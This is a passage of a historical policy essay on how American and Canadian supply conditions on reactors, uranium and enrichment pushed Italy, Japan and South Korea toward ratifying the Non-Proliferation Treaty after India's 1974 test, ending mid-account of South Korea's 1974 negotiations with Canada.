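# Nuclear supply conditions as leverage for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

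## The treaty, the technology and how a supplier gains leverage

A condition of supply is something a buyer must do or accept before a seller will deliver. In the nuclear trade, the sellers are governments or companies that need a government's licence to export, and their conditions are often political. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, some of these governments began telling buyers that to get reactors, uranium or reactor fuel, they would have to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or open all their civilian nuclear activities to international inspectors. Proposals to tie the supply of AI chips to international rules also raise the question of how much a seller can obtain this way.

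Scholars disagree about how far suppliers used nuclear supplies as leverage. In *The smiling Buddha effect*, a study of Canadian and American policy after the Indian test, O'Mahoney (2020) finds that both countries made reluctant states fear for their supplies, and that this fear was crucial to several decisions to ratify. He is arguing against Swango (2014), among others. Swango concluded from diplomatic documents that the United States was not willing to use fuel as leverage to make states join. It is easy to mistake a threat that came before a ratification for its cause. Telling the difference requires some knowledge of what a member gives up under the treaty, what a reactor needs after it starts running, and what else a buyer could have bought.

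### What a member gives up and what it gets

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition, and every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a notice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. A signatory becomes bound only when it ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal confirmation, and a state that had not signed by 1970 can accede instead. Italy and Japan both signed and then waited for years before ratifying.

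Article II contains the main pledge. A non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", or to seek help in making them. The words about other devices matter because they rule out even explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, and India called its own test peaceful.

Under Article III.1, the member also accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are a system of accounts for nuclear material, which inspectors check. Inspections under this system do not start on the day of joining, because Article III.4 requires the member to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA first. A state that joins late must open those talks no later than the day it deposits its ratification or accession, and the agreement must take effect within eighteen months of their start. A government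 can therefore meet a supplier's condition of membership up to eighteen months before inspectors have the right to check all of this material. Some members miss the deadline, and the IAEA reported that three non-nuclear-weapon members still had no such agreement in force at the end of 2024.

In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. This general promise of cooperation gives no member a claim to a particular reactor at a particular price. The United States, and later other suppliers, held that it did not cover the most sensitive technologies.

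Article X also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if the member itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Inspecting the purchase or inspecting the country

Article III.2 forbids parties to provide nuclear material, or equipment especially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under "the safeguards required by this Article". Since Article III.1 describes comprehensive inspection, one could read this as a ban on sales to any country that keeps some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The suppliers settled on a narrower reading, under which inspections cover the exported goods and the nuclear material that passes through them, but not the buyer's other facilities.

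Article III.2 left a large gap. A government outside the treaty could buy a power reactor, let inspectors count the fuel going in and out, and run a home-built reactor and a plutonium plant a few kilometres away that no inspector ever entered, all without buyer or seller breaking a rule. A neighbour that had joined had opened all its sites to inspectors and given up the weapons option, yet it was buying in the same market. The treaty by itself therefore put governments that stayed out at little disadvantage in the supply market. To change that, some supplier had to demand more than Article III.2 did.

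The IAEA's item-specific agreements, which most of the literature calls item safeguards, cover only the material, facilities and equipment they list. The state promises not to use those items for a nuclear weapon or to further any military purpose, according to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*. The system is older than the NPT. Its rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), date from 1965, with extensions in 1966 and 1968. Most of the agreements are attached to a sale. *Past, Current Status and the Future of Safeguards Implementation*, a paper on inspection practice, traces them to cooperation agreements between supplier and buyer or to a request from the state itself. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT, still have them.

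Full-scope safeguards, which the IAEA calls "comprehensive", apply to all peaceful nuclear activities in a country. *United States Nuclear Export Controls* (McManus and Marshall, 1980) defines them as covering everything within a nation's jurisdiction, "not just with respect to material supplied by another nation". Every non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT has to accept them, but a state can also accept them without joining. The IAEA's *Technical Study on Different Modalities of the Application of Safeguards* (1989) lists voluntary full-scope agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states as a separate type.

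A supplier who wants more than item safeguards can therefore ask for either treaty membership or full-scope safeguards without membership. How much the difference matters to the buyer depends on why it has stayed out. If it wants to keep a particular plant closed to inspectors, it will object to both demands about equally. If it resents a treaty that lets five states keep their weapons and forbids them to the rest, it will find inspection without membership much easier to accept. For the supplier, membership brings the Article II pledge at once, with inspection to follow, and also binds the buyer's own exports. A full-scope agreement already in force brings inspectors but not the treaty's pledge. Canada's export policy of December 1976 accepted either one.

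Before exporters could apply even the narrow reading of Article III.2, they needed a definition of "especially designed or prepared" equipment, which the treaty does not provide. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier states, some of which had not yet joined the treaty, met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition and on common terms of sale. The group, which became known as the Zangger Committee (2026), recalls in a working paper that it wanted these terms to rest on "fair commercial competition", presumably because a seller that insisted on inspectors could lose the order to one that did not.

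By 1972 the group had agreed on two memoranda. Memorandum A covers materials such as uranium and plutonium, and memorandum B covers equipment, including reactors and the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Together they make up the "trigger list", so called because exporting a listed item triggers IAEA safeguards. A buyer outside the treaty could not divert the material to nuclear explosives, had to accept IAEA safeguards on the material and equipment, and could not resell either to another non-member unless that country also accepted safeguards on it.

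The committee's decisions are not legally binding. Each member applies them through its own export controls, and most told the IAEA so in identical letters, which the agency circulated in September 1974. The list was incomplete at first (plants for making heavy water were added only in December 1978). Still, a buyer could no longer use competition among members to avoid inspection of the purchase itself. The rules did not cover the buyer's other facilities or require it to join the treaty. A common rule requiring full-scope safeguards came only in 1992.

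### Reactors, fuel and who depended on whom

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water, needs fuel with about 3 per cent, and raising the proportion is called enrichment. Neff and Jacoby (1979) describe the supply chain in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study for the US Department of Energy. A mill extracts uranium from ore, a conversion plant turns it into a gas, an enrichment plant raises the uranium-235 content, and a fabricator presses the product into pellets and builds fuel assemblies. The operator replaces between a fifth and a third of the fuel about once a year. Only a few countries could enrich uranium commercially, so anyone who bought a light-water reactor in 1970 would depend on one of them for a long time.

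A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, without enrichment, because heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. The owner of a CANDU, the Canadian design, needs uranium, heavy water and probably Canadian engineers, but no enrichment plant at home or abroad.

Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, matters because plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. An enrichment plant can also produce material for either use. A country that builds either kind of plant depends less on foreign fuel and gets closer to weapons material. A policy paper in the Ford Library describes the general American practice as selling power reactors and low-enriched fuel but not enrichment or reprocessing plants. That practice kept buyers away from weapons material and kept them coming back for fuel. Neff and Jacoby point out, however, that buyers who feel insecure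 about foreign fuel have a reason to build their own plants. A supplier that often makes threats or changes its terms therefore gives its customers a motive to do so.

Around 1970, countries that wanted to avoid American supply conditions had few other suppliers to turn to. *Overview of Nuclear Export Policies of Major Foreign Supplier Nations* (1977), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, cites industry figures showing that American firms won 85 per cent of the available export orders through 1972 but only 42 per cent over the next three years. GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) reports a similar decline in the American share of power reactor orders outside the communist world, from 86 per cent in 1970–1973 to less than half in 1974–1979.

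The competitors differed widely in what they could offer. France made its first reactor export in 1969, to Belgium, through a company that had learned the trade under an American licence. West Germany was also selling light-water reactors. Canada sold the CANDU, heavy water and uranium. *Government Support*, on the blog Atomic Insights, counts one British power reactor sold to Japan and one to Italy, so the 1977 audit is not quite right that Britain exported only small research and training reactors.

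The United States kept its dominance longer in enrichment. Neff and Jacoby estimated that in 1979 contracts with the US government still met roughly 90 per cent of demand outside the centrally planned economies. The Soviet Union was the first real alternative, and France bought enrichment from it in 1971. Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German venture, made its first commercial deliveries in 1976, and the French-led Eurodif was due to follow in 1979.

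The United States, South Africa, Canada, France and Niger produced 97 per cent of non-communist uranium in 1977. South Africa was outside the NPT, and its contracts, as far as outsiders knew their terms, required safeguards but did not mention NPT membership. Buying from South Africa may have been an easy way for the owner of a heavy-water reactor to avoid Canada's conditions. It did much less for the owner of a light-water reactor, because control was tightest at enrichment. South African uranium still had to pass through an American or Soviet enrichment plant, where the enricher's conditions attached to it. Most Canadian uranium also went through American plants.

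The United States weakened its own leverage in 1974, when it stopped signing long-term enrichment contracts because it had run short of capacity. It then had little to offer new customers in exchange for joining the treaty.

### When a buyer joins

Neff and Jacoby write of a "sovereign" price. When only a few countries sell something, the buyer may have to pay partly in money and partly by giving up some freedom of action, and there is a limit to how much of either it will pay. One can write the limit down. Let V be the value to the buyer of the supply it gets if it meets the condition, C the cost of joining, and O the value of its outside option, meaning the best it can do without meeting the condition. The buyer joins if

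V − C > O.

The cost C includes giving up the weapons option, accepting intrusive inspections, and whatever it takes to overcome domestic opposition to the treaty. The outside option can be another country's reactor, coal, oil, a home-built plant, or the same supplier's uranium bought through an intermediary with less strict conditions.

In a hypothetical case, supply is worth 100 to the buyer and the drawbacks of joining the treaty amount to 30, so joining leaves it with 70. The buyer joins if its best alternative is worth less than 70 and refuses if it is worth more. It would therefore join if the alternative were worth 50, but refuse if a rival supplier raised that to 80, even though the reactor and the treaty had not changed.

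The condition can be rearranged as C < V − O. The right-hand side is the supplier's leverage, the difference in value between its offer and the state's next best option. It is 50 in the first case and 20 in the second. If C is zero or negative, the state wanted to join anyway, and a threat adds nothing even when ratification follows promptly. If C is larger than V − O, the threat fails. The threat changes the decision only for states in between, which dislike joining but dislike losing the supply more. Ratification after a threat is therefore weak evidence on its own that the threat worked. One also needs to know whether the government was already moving towards the treaty and what it could have bought elsewhere.

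This assumes that the buyer believes the threat. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that the supplier will give in and deliver anyway. With the alternative at 50, holding out is worth half of 100 plus half of 50, or 75, which is more than the 70 from joining. With these numbers, the threat stops working once the buyer puts the chance of a bluff above 40 per cent. Buyers had reason to doubt the threat, since refusing a sale costs the supplier money and may strain an alliance. O'Mahoney suggests that America's many alliance ties made it harder for Washington to be as blunt as Canada, which made supply explicitly conditional.

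V and O also change for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The oil crisis of 1973–74 made nuclear power more important to Western Europe and Japan, and made oil a worse alternative. That would have raised reactor and fuel sellers' leverage over those countries, just as new competitors were beginning to lower it.

### After delivery

Before a sale, the supplier can withhold everything. Once the reactor is running, it can withhold fuel, spare parts, technical help and future sales, but it cannot in practice take the reactor back. Its leverage may still rise at that point if the plant is a light-water reactor and only one enricher can supply it, because the buyer has invested heavily in a plant that is useless without fuel. Neff and Jacoby note that the penalty for "doing without" can be quite great when supply is cut off suddenly after such an investment. In the same invented units, suppose the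 running plant is worth 100 to the buyer, but only 20 without the supplier's fuel. The buyer would lose 80 by refusing the supplier's demand, so it will accept one that loses it 30. If a second enricher offers fuel on slightly worse terms, so that the plant is still worth 90, refusing loses the buyer only 10 and the same demand fails. The owner of a heavy-water reactor may be able to replace the fuel with uranium from another mine or from its own deposits, which would leave the supplier with only parts, expertise and the next sale to withhold.

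A fuel cut-off also works slowly. Neff and Jacoby calculated how long a country could keep generating if deliveries stopped completely and it could find no substitute. Without uranium deliveries, most major nuclear nations could continue for three to six years, and small programmes for somewhat less. Without enrichment, a country could still have several years. The delay comes from fuel already in the processing chain and the stocks that utilities had built up by the late 1970s. An operator can extend it by running the reactor at lower power; going down to 75 per cent early in a fuel cycle adds about four months. For oil, they estimated that a supplier's failure would rarely take more than three months to cause economic damage. When Canada withheld uranium under contract with Japan and other customers in 1977, it interrupted the chain at the stage where a cut-off takes longest to have an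 effect. Stopping the finished fuel assemblies would have an effect much sooner, since an assembly made for one reactor generally does not fit another.

The delay gives a buyer time to look for another supplier, negotiate, or wait for a change of government in the supplying country. It also weakens fuel supply as a deterrent to withdrawal from the treaty. On those 1979 estimates, a member that gave its three months' notice under Article X could keep running its reactors for years after leaving. A country that plans to order more reactors has more to lose by withdrawing, because the supplier can still refuse the next one.

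## India's 1974 test and the ratifications of Italy and Japan

The United States, the biggest seller of reactors and fuel, gave the treaty little help in its first four years in force. On 5 February 1969, the day he sent the treaty to the Senate, President Nixon ruled out pressing other countries to ratify it. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, passed the order on to the rest of the government in *National Security Decision Memorandum 6*. American officials were not to try to get other countries, particularly West Germany, to follow suit. They were to dissociate the government from any plan to do so, while sounding optimistic in public.

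The order still allowed persuasion. On the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969) commissioned a study of how the United States could influence key countries' decisions to sign or ratify. In practice, according to O'Mahoney, the State Department argued for ratification only half-heartedly. A buyer outside the treaty had little reason to worry about its fuel supply.

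Nixon went further with Japan. The *Memorandum for the President's File*, since published by the State Department, records his talk with Prime Minister Eisaku Sato in San Clemente, California, on 7 January 1972. Sato asked whether Japan should move quickly to ratify. Nixon answered that each nation should decide for itself and that he was not pressing Japan. He then added that Japan "might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and asked Sato to forget the remark. A little later he suggested that Japan would do better to give its neighbours some cause for concern and not to specify what it would never do. Ratifying the NPT would have meant specifying that Japan would not acquire nuclear weapons. Sato replied that all Japanese abhor nuclear weapons.

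According to O'Mahoney, Kissinger told Nixon in June 1972 that he had "mumbled around" when the State Department wanted him to support the treaty publicly in Tokyo, and that he had privately assured Sato that the San Clemente line was still policy. In February 1973 he advised Sato to ignore anyone who said otherwise. Japanese ministers therefore heard two American positions, and the one against ratification came from the president.

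### How the test changed supplier policy

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* says the plutonium almost certainly came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards. The United States had provided heavy water. In June, Kissinger, by now secretary of state, admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" as well, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

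Five days after the test, the State Department's *National Security Study Memorandum 202* ordered a review of American policy on the treaty. A draft response, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*, followed on 21 June. It listed 83 parties and 23 countries that had signed without ratifying. Officials thought Japan, Italy and West Germany were reasonably likely to join within a year. They were least sure of Japan and Italy, where the Indian test had given opponents of ratification a new argument. The paper recommended telling Japan of America's "intense interest" in ratification that year and approaching Italy as soon as it had formed a government.

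The same officials understood that fuel gave them leverage. But the committee did not include a threat to withhold fuel in its urgent recommendations on Italy and Japan, and it warned that pressure tactics could drive buyers to turn to less strict suppliers or build their own plants. At a meeting on 12 July, Kissinger asked how long the leverage would last. An official named Pollack estimated about fifteen years, after which other countries would have the technology, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*. Kissinger's more immediate worry was that sellers would compete by offering the least intrusive safeguards.

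The decision to push for ratifications came out of another staff meeting in early August. (O'Mahoney dates it to 8 August 1974; the transcript that the National Security Archive posted is dated 2 August.) Fred Iklé, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Winston Lord, the head of policy planning at the State Department, had to persuade Kissinger. Lord argued that the treaty already existed, had legal consequences for exports and, unlike most other rules, prohibited peaceful explosions. Kissinger doubted that the United States could make anyone ratify. Iklé replied that he meant Japan and Italy, "where they are close to a decision", and that making nuclear deliveries or technical cooperation contingent on membership might persuade them to ratify. By the end of August, Iklé and Lord had listed early ratification by important signatories as one of three lines of effort, alongside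 export controls and talks with India, in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*.

The invented buyer from the earlier example shows why they chose countries that were close to joining. When joining cost 30, the threat stopped working once the buyer put the chance of a bluff above 40 per cent. If joining costs only 10, the threat works until that chance reaches 80 per cent. A vague warning can therefore persuade a government that only mildly dislikes the treaty to join. But such a government is also the most likely to ratify without a warning, which makes the warning's effect hard to measure.

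Canada reacted more strongly because its own reactor had made the plutonium. A. E. Ritchie, the senior official in its foreign ministry, told Kissinger in June 1974 that the issue was protecting the treaty: "Not India, but the others." In July, Kissinger's advisers still disagreed about what Canada would do. According to State Department minutes, Iklé described the Canadians as "agonizing" over whether to put safeguards ahead of reactor sales, while Lord called them very firm.

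Lord was right. In December 1974 the Canadian government announced a far stricter safeguards policy in the House of Commons. O'Mahoney, citing a CIA report from March 1975, adds that Canada would make no nuclear deals with countries that had not ratified the treaty. If the CIA was right, this was stricter than Canada's December 1976 policy, which let buyers accept full-scope safeguards instead of ratifying. Canada also demanded ratification from South Korea over a reactor sale and from Italy over uranium.

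### Italy and the three levers

The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* lists Italy among the governments that were not ready to sign the treaty in 1968. In 1973 Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, removed a large technical obstacle by reaching a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on behalf of its non-nuclear-weapon members. After the Indian test, a strategy journal published a call for Italian nuclear weapons, and the argument went on in the press for weeks. Roberto Gaja, the foreign ministry's secretary general, and Roberto Ducci, its political director, wanted to delay or avoid ratification. O'Mahoney finds that American, British and West German diplomats all remarked that Italy had lost interest.

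In May 1974 Ducci did not think Italy would lose any fuel by delaying ratification. He had seen no sign that American deliveries depended on it, and he pointed out that the United States supplied other countries outside the treaty. He was right at the time, but American officials then set out to make him less sure. The embassy in Rome wrote in December that it would regret anything that preserved the Italians' "sense of surety" about receiving supplies without joining the treaty. In February 1975, when Ducci argued that Italy would face lighter safeguards outside the treaty, Iklé told him that non-members "may increasingly be at disadvantage". No American official told Italy in these exchanges that its fuel would stop.

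Italy wanted credit from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that finances purchases of American goods, because the oil crisis had made nuclear power urgent. This gave the hints more substance. In late 1974 Arnaldo Angelini, the president of the state power company Enel, asked several American officials, including President Ford, to help finance an expansion that included four nuclear plants. The State Department advised Kissinger to reply that the United States would welcome prompt ratification, which would help remove "potential legal and political obstacles" to cooperation. In January 1975 Iklé warned the Italian diplomat Eric Da Rin more bluntly that if Italy did not ratify, Congress would assert itself, and relations over credit and nuclear cooperation could deteriorate. Da Rin complained that everyone was pressuring Italy.

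Iklé had presented the threat as a prediction about what Congress would do. This probably made it easier to believe, since Congress had fewer reasons than the administration to give way for the sake of the alliance. It also allowed the administration to deny that it had set a condition.

When Canadian Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, Prime Minister Aldo Moro and his foreign minister, Mariano Rumor, made clear that they very much wanted to buy Canadian uranium. The Canadians promised only to consider the request seriously after Italy had ratified both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the safeguards agreement, and even then they would not guarantee a contract.

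Canada's demand was the most explicit of the three, but it concerned uranium, which was easier to buy elsewhere than enrichment. The main alternative to American enrichment was the Soviet Union, which had co-sponsored the treaty and supported tighter export controls. American fuel therefore provided more leverage than Canadian uranium, but the United States used that leverage only through hints.

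### The waiver and the decision in Rome

Italian officials looked for a way to keep their fuel supply without joining the treaty. Under Article 25(b) of the Euratom agreement, IAEA inspections would last only as long as the states concerned were parties to the NPT. If Italy stayed out, it would lack the safeguards required by its other agreements, including those under which it bought fuel. Italy therefore asked for a waiver of Article 25(b), which would have given it the inspections its suppliers wanted without the treaty's pledge. Staying out would then have been almost as good for Italy as joining, and the United States and Canada would have lost most of their leverage.

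The Americans and Italy's European partners understood this and refused. They told Italy that the safeguards agreement would not enter into force until every affected state, including Italy, had joined the treaty. One official said that if Italy would only ratify, "the whole problem would go away".

The refusal also meant that Italy was delaying its neighbours. They would have had reason to press Italy even if no supplier had mentioned fuel, so their pressure is hard to separate from the suppliers'.

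The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy ratified it on 2 May, together with West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. O'Mahoney shows that American encouragement, which some historians credit for several of these ratifications, cannot explain those of West Germany and the Netherlands, because their parliaments had approved the treaty before the Indian test. He also finds no sign that American officials targeted Belgium.

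Moro explained the decision to the Italian ambassador in Tokyo by saying that Italy badly needed uranium for its power programme and that its Western suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". Like Moro, Rumor tied the decision to long-term supplies of fuel. Moro had overruled his own senior diplomats, which gave him a reason to blame foreigners, and "unmistakably" describes Canada's position better than that of the United States. But Gaja's behaviour supports Moro's account, because it shows that he took the American hints seriously. Gaja had opposed ratification, yet when he became ambassador to Washington in July 1975, he used his first meeting to make sure that there would be no cut-off of enriched uranium.

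According to John Volpe, the American ambassador in Rome, the pressure worked by making Gaja's and Ducci's political superiors, who had paid little attention to the treaty, aware of the possible consequences of further delay. He thought it never changed Gaja's or Ducci's own mind.

### Japan and the reactors for Egypt and Israel

Japan signed the treaty shortly before it took effect in 1970. Drawing on foreign ministry documents, Takeda notes in *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party agreed to this only if it could review the treaty carefully before ratification. U. Alexis Johnson, a former American ambassador to Tokyo, told Kissinger's August meeting he had heard that the main argument for ratifying since then was that Japan might otherwise, over time, lose the United States as a supplier of commercial fuel.

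American policy had just made that argument much harder to believe. Before the Indian test, the United States had begun discussing the sale of reactors and fuel to Egypt, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Israel, which had not signed it. It announced the planned agreements in June 1974. A Japanese nuclear official reported that Kinji Moriyama, the head of the Science and Technology Agency, and other opponents of the treaty immediately cited them as proof that Japan did not need to join to get fuel. The official also said that right-wing politicians were now openly advocating keeping a nuclear option, which none would have done two months earlier. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka announced that ratification was under serious reconsideration.

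According to the State Department paper, the offers did include special terms, such as American rights to influence where the buyers reprocessed fuel and stored plutonium, and a ban on using American-derived material in peaceful explosions. At first, though, the safeguards covered only the reactors the United States would supply. After members of Congress criticised the deals, the administration demanded safeguards on all nuclear facilities in both countries, which brought the terms roughly into line with those for treaty members. Israel then backed away, perhaps because inspectors would have had to enter the Dimona reactor, which had served its weapons programme. The United States signed no agreement with Egypt or Israel until August 1976, two months after Japan had ratified. The American embassy in Tokyo reported in July 1975 that the tighter terms had largely removed Japanese doubts about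 the offers.

More restrictions followed. In November 1975 the main exporters, including Japan, met in London as the group later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The embassy later found that Japanese industry had become convinced its future supply depended on ratification. A trade ministry official said companies were alarmed by how strict the rules were for countries outside the treaty.

I have found no equivalent in Tokyo of what Trudeau told Moro in Rome.

 

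In O'Mahoney's account, American officials told Japan that joining the treaty would bring benefits. In February 1975 Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told the Japanese ambassador that ratification would strengthen Japan's voice in dealings with supplier nations. Kissinger wrote in September that ratification would "simplify a number of other matters", including exports of certain nuclear materials and equipment. Early in 1976 Iklé told visiting members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Congress would more readily support transactions with treaty members. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs wondered in a cable to its Tokyo embassy whether the Americans had given Japan conditions that Australia did not know about.

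### Kissinger takes back the message

Japanese opponents of the treaty could also cite Nixon. A diplomat, Toshio Yamazaki, reported in March 1974 that opponents in the cabinet claimed the United States had lost its enthusiasm for the NPT. In September the disarmament ambassador, Masahiro Nishibori, told American officials that this claim came from reports, which Washington had never denied, that Nixon had advised Sato not to ratify. Nishibori thought it could settle the matter if Ford, on his visit to Tokyo in November, told Tanaka "even in a low-key way" that he hoped for ratification.

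Kissinger's briefing notes for the visit duly included a line welcoming Japan's intention to ratify. He also advised Ford against "heavy pressure", from which the historians Cameron and Rabinowitz infer that the United States played little part in Japan's decision. O'Mahoney thinks they misread the episode, and the fact that Nishibori had asked for a few words of encouragement supports him. Even so, in February 1975 the embassy still reported a growing feeling that Washington did not care, and the senior politician Yasuhiro Nakasone was citing Kissinger's earlier comments as evidence. On 24 February Ingersoll formally told the Japanese ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible.

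By then Japan had a new prime minister, Takeo Miki, who had announced in January that he was determined to ratify. Takeda describes an internal paper from that month in which the foreign ministry already argued, as the government later would, that the treaty served nuclear disarmament, that Japan had no realistic prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons anyway, and that early ratification was necessary to secure enriched uranium from the United States. So the ministry was worried about fuel before Ingersoll delivered his message and before the suppliers met in London. The hints and tighter terms of 1974 may have caused the worry, or officials may have been collecting every available argument for a ratification they already wanted.

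Fuel supply was not what persuaded the politicians delaying the treaty in Japan. The government submitted it to the Diet on 25 April 1975, but resistance in the ruling party delayed it until the next session. The party's right wing mostly complained about defence policy and the limits on bringing American nuclear weapons into Japan. Its leaders wanted a joint statement on the security relationship with the United States, which Miki agreed to issue when he visited Washington that summer. The foreign ministry had hesitated to ask for another American guarantee, partly because ratification might then seem to result from American pressure. Open threats over fuel would presumably have carried the same risk. The lower house passed the treaty in April 1976 and the upper house in May, and Japan ratified on 8 June. Membership did not make its supplies secure, since Canada withheld contracted uranium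 from Japan the following year.

### Waiting for acceptable inspections

Perhaps both governments were simply waiting to learn what inspections they would have to accept. There is good evidence for this in Japan's case. At San Clemente, according to the State Department record, Sato asked his ambassador whether inspection was the only thing holding up ratification, and the ambassador said it was. Japanese companies had worried since 1967 that inspectors would disrupt their plants or leak industrial secrets. Japanese officials also wanted equal treatment, and in 1968 they had told their West German counterparts that Euratom's safeguards were less strict than the IAEA's.

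Italy's diplomats were plainly objecting to something other than inspections. If inspections had been the real obstacle, Italy should have ratified the treaty soon after the inspection terms were settled in 1973. Instead it ratified two years later, and in the meantime asked for the inspections without the treaty.

Japan is harder to judge because the dates are uncertain. According to Takeda, the talks with the IAEA were nearly finished in February 1974, three months before the Indian test and almost a year before Miki's announcement. If so, inspection terms do not explain why Japan moved when it did. O'Mahoney, however, describes Japan as still negotiating with the agency after the test. If the talks ran into early 1975, they match Miki's timetable rather well. Either way, good terms were not enough to get the treaty through the ruling party, and approval took more than another year.

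According to Takeda, the head of the IAEA's negotiating team warned that Japan would face substantial consequences if it failed to ratify after winning such large concessions, and the American representative to the agency predicted harsh criticism from Congress. The United States was also trying to make joining easier. It had offered to put some of its own commercial plants under IAEA safeguards to answer the complaint that inspections were discriminatory. The State Department paper recommended completing those arrangements by the end of 1974, partly to help bring in Japan, West Germany and Italy.

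The forecast in that paper is the closest thing to an estimate of what would have happened without the threats. The paper, written after the Indian test but before the campaign of pressure, rated Italy and Japan reasonably likely to join within a year. Italy took a little over ten months and Japan almost two years. That suggests the pressure did more to speed up ratification, or to stop it from slipping, than to reverse a refusal. It may still have mattered a great deal, since in early 1975 Nishibori thought it "a foregone conclusion" that Japan would never ratify if it did not do so then. The case that supply threats were decisive is stronger for Italy, where the prime minister gave them as his reason and his diplomats had tried to escape them. In Japan, fuel was one argument among several, and the withdrawal of Nixon's advice and the promise of a security statement probably mattered at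 least as much.

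## Canada's reactor sale and South Korea's ratification, 1973 to 1976

South Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1968 but took almost seven years to ratify it. The government attributed the delay to China and North Korea being outside the treaty. South Korea had been trying to build a bomb since the early 1970s, though its delegates insisted at a review conference in May 1975 that it had never delayed in order to keep a nuclear option open. In *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, Jang (2017) concluded from South Korean, Canadian and American archives that South Korea ratified because Canada would not otherwise sell it a reactor, and that it wanted the reactor partly for the plutonium. Most historians have assumed that the United States made it ratify.

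### Why Seoul wanted heavy-water reactors

Park Chung-hee, the general who had ruled South Korea since the early 1960s, lost confidence in American protection in 1970, when Nixon decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976*, Burr's collection of declassified documents, describes the secret weapons programme that followed, known as the 890 Project. In 1972 the government chose plutonium as its route to a bomb, which required importing a suitable reactor and a reprocessing plant.

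South Korea looked for a reprocessing plant first. According to Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, South Korean officials approached two American companies and a Japanese one in January 1972, but American opposition ended those efforts. In May they began talks with France. France was outside the treaty, and its atomic energy commission exported nuclear technology with considerable independence from the government.

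The reactors South Korea was buying from the United States were of little use for making a bomb. Westinghouse had been building a light-water reactor there since 1971, and a second was under negotiation. South Korea could run them only on American enriched uranium and could not reprocess the used fuel without American consent. Canada's CANDU reactor needs no enriched uranium, and operators can refuel it while it runs, which makes the plutonium much harder for inspectors to account for.

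South Korea also had ordinary reasons to want a CANDU. A delegation that visited Canada in mid-1973 reported that the reactor would cost more to build than a light-water reactor but less to fuel. A CANDU would also reduce South Korea's dependence on a single supplier of enriched uranium, the kind of dependence that gave suppliers leverage over Italy and Japan.

It is hard to say how much South Korea's interest in a bomb influenced its choice of a Canadian reactor. Burr warns that South Korean records of Park's weapons decisions may not exist. Jang says that the weapons programme needed plutonium from Canadian reactors, but the source is a 2017 Korean magazine article. Better evidence of a weapons motive is that South Korea also wanted an NRX, a research reactor like India's CIRUS that generates no electricity.

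Canada needed customers and was keen to sell both. It was the only producer of heavy-water reactors in a market that light-water reactors dominated. James Gray visited Seoul in April 1973 as president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company that sold the CANDU. Shaul Eisenberg, the broker who arranged the trip, received an $18 million commission and reportedly shared some of it with powerful South Korean politicians.

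In August, Ross Campbell, Canada's ambassador to Japan, who also handled Korean affairs, opened official negotiations. He told South Korean ministers that Canada regarded the CANDU and NRX reactors as one package, and asked about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The acting foreign minister replied that the National Assembly had been busy with the budget and other domestic matters, and that the government had no immediate plans to ratify. This was a poor excuse, since Park controlled the Assembly. Campbell said the question was of practical interest to Canada, and the talks continued.

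### The terms of June 1974

By early May 1974 the two governments had almost finished the nuclear cooperation agreement required before any sale. The talks initially continued after India's nuclear test on 18 May. On 23 May the Canadian embassy said Ottawa accepted the latest draft and wanted to sign as soon as possible, and on 29 May the two sides were still discussing how the agreement would enter into force.

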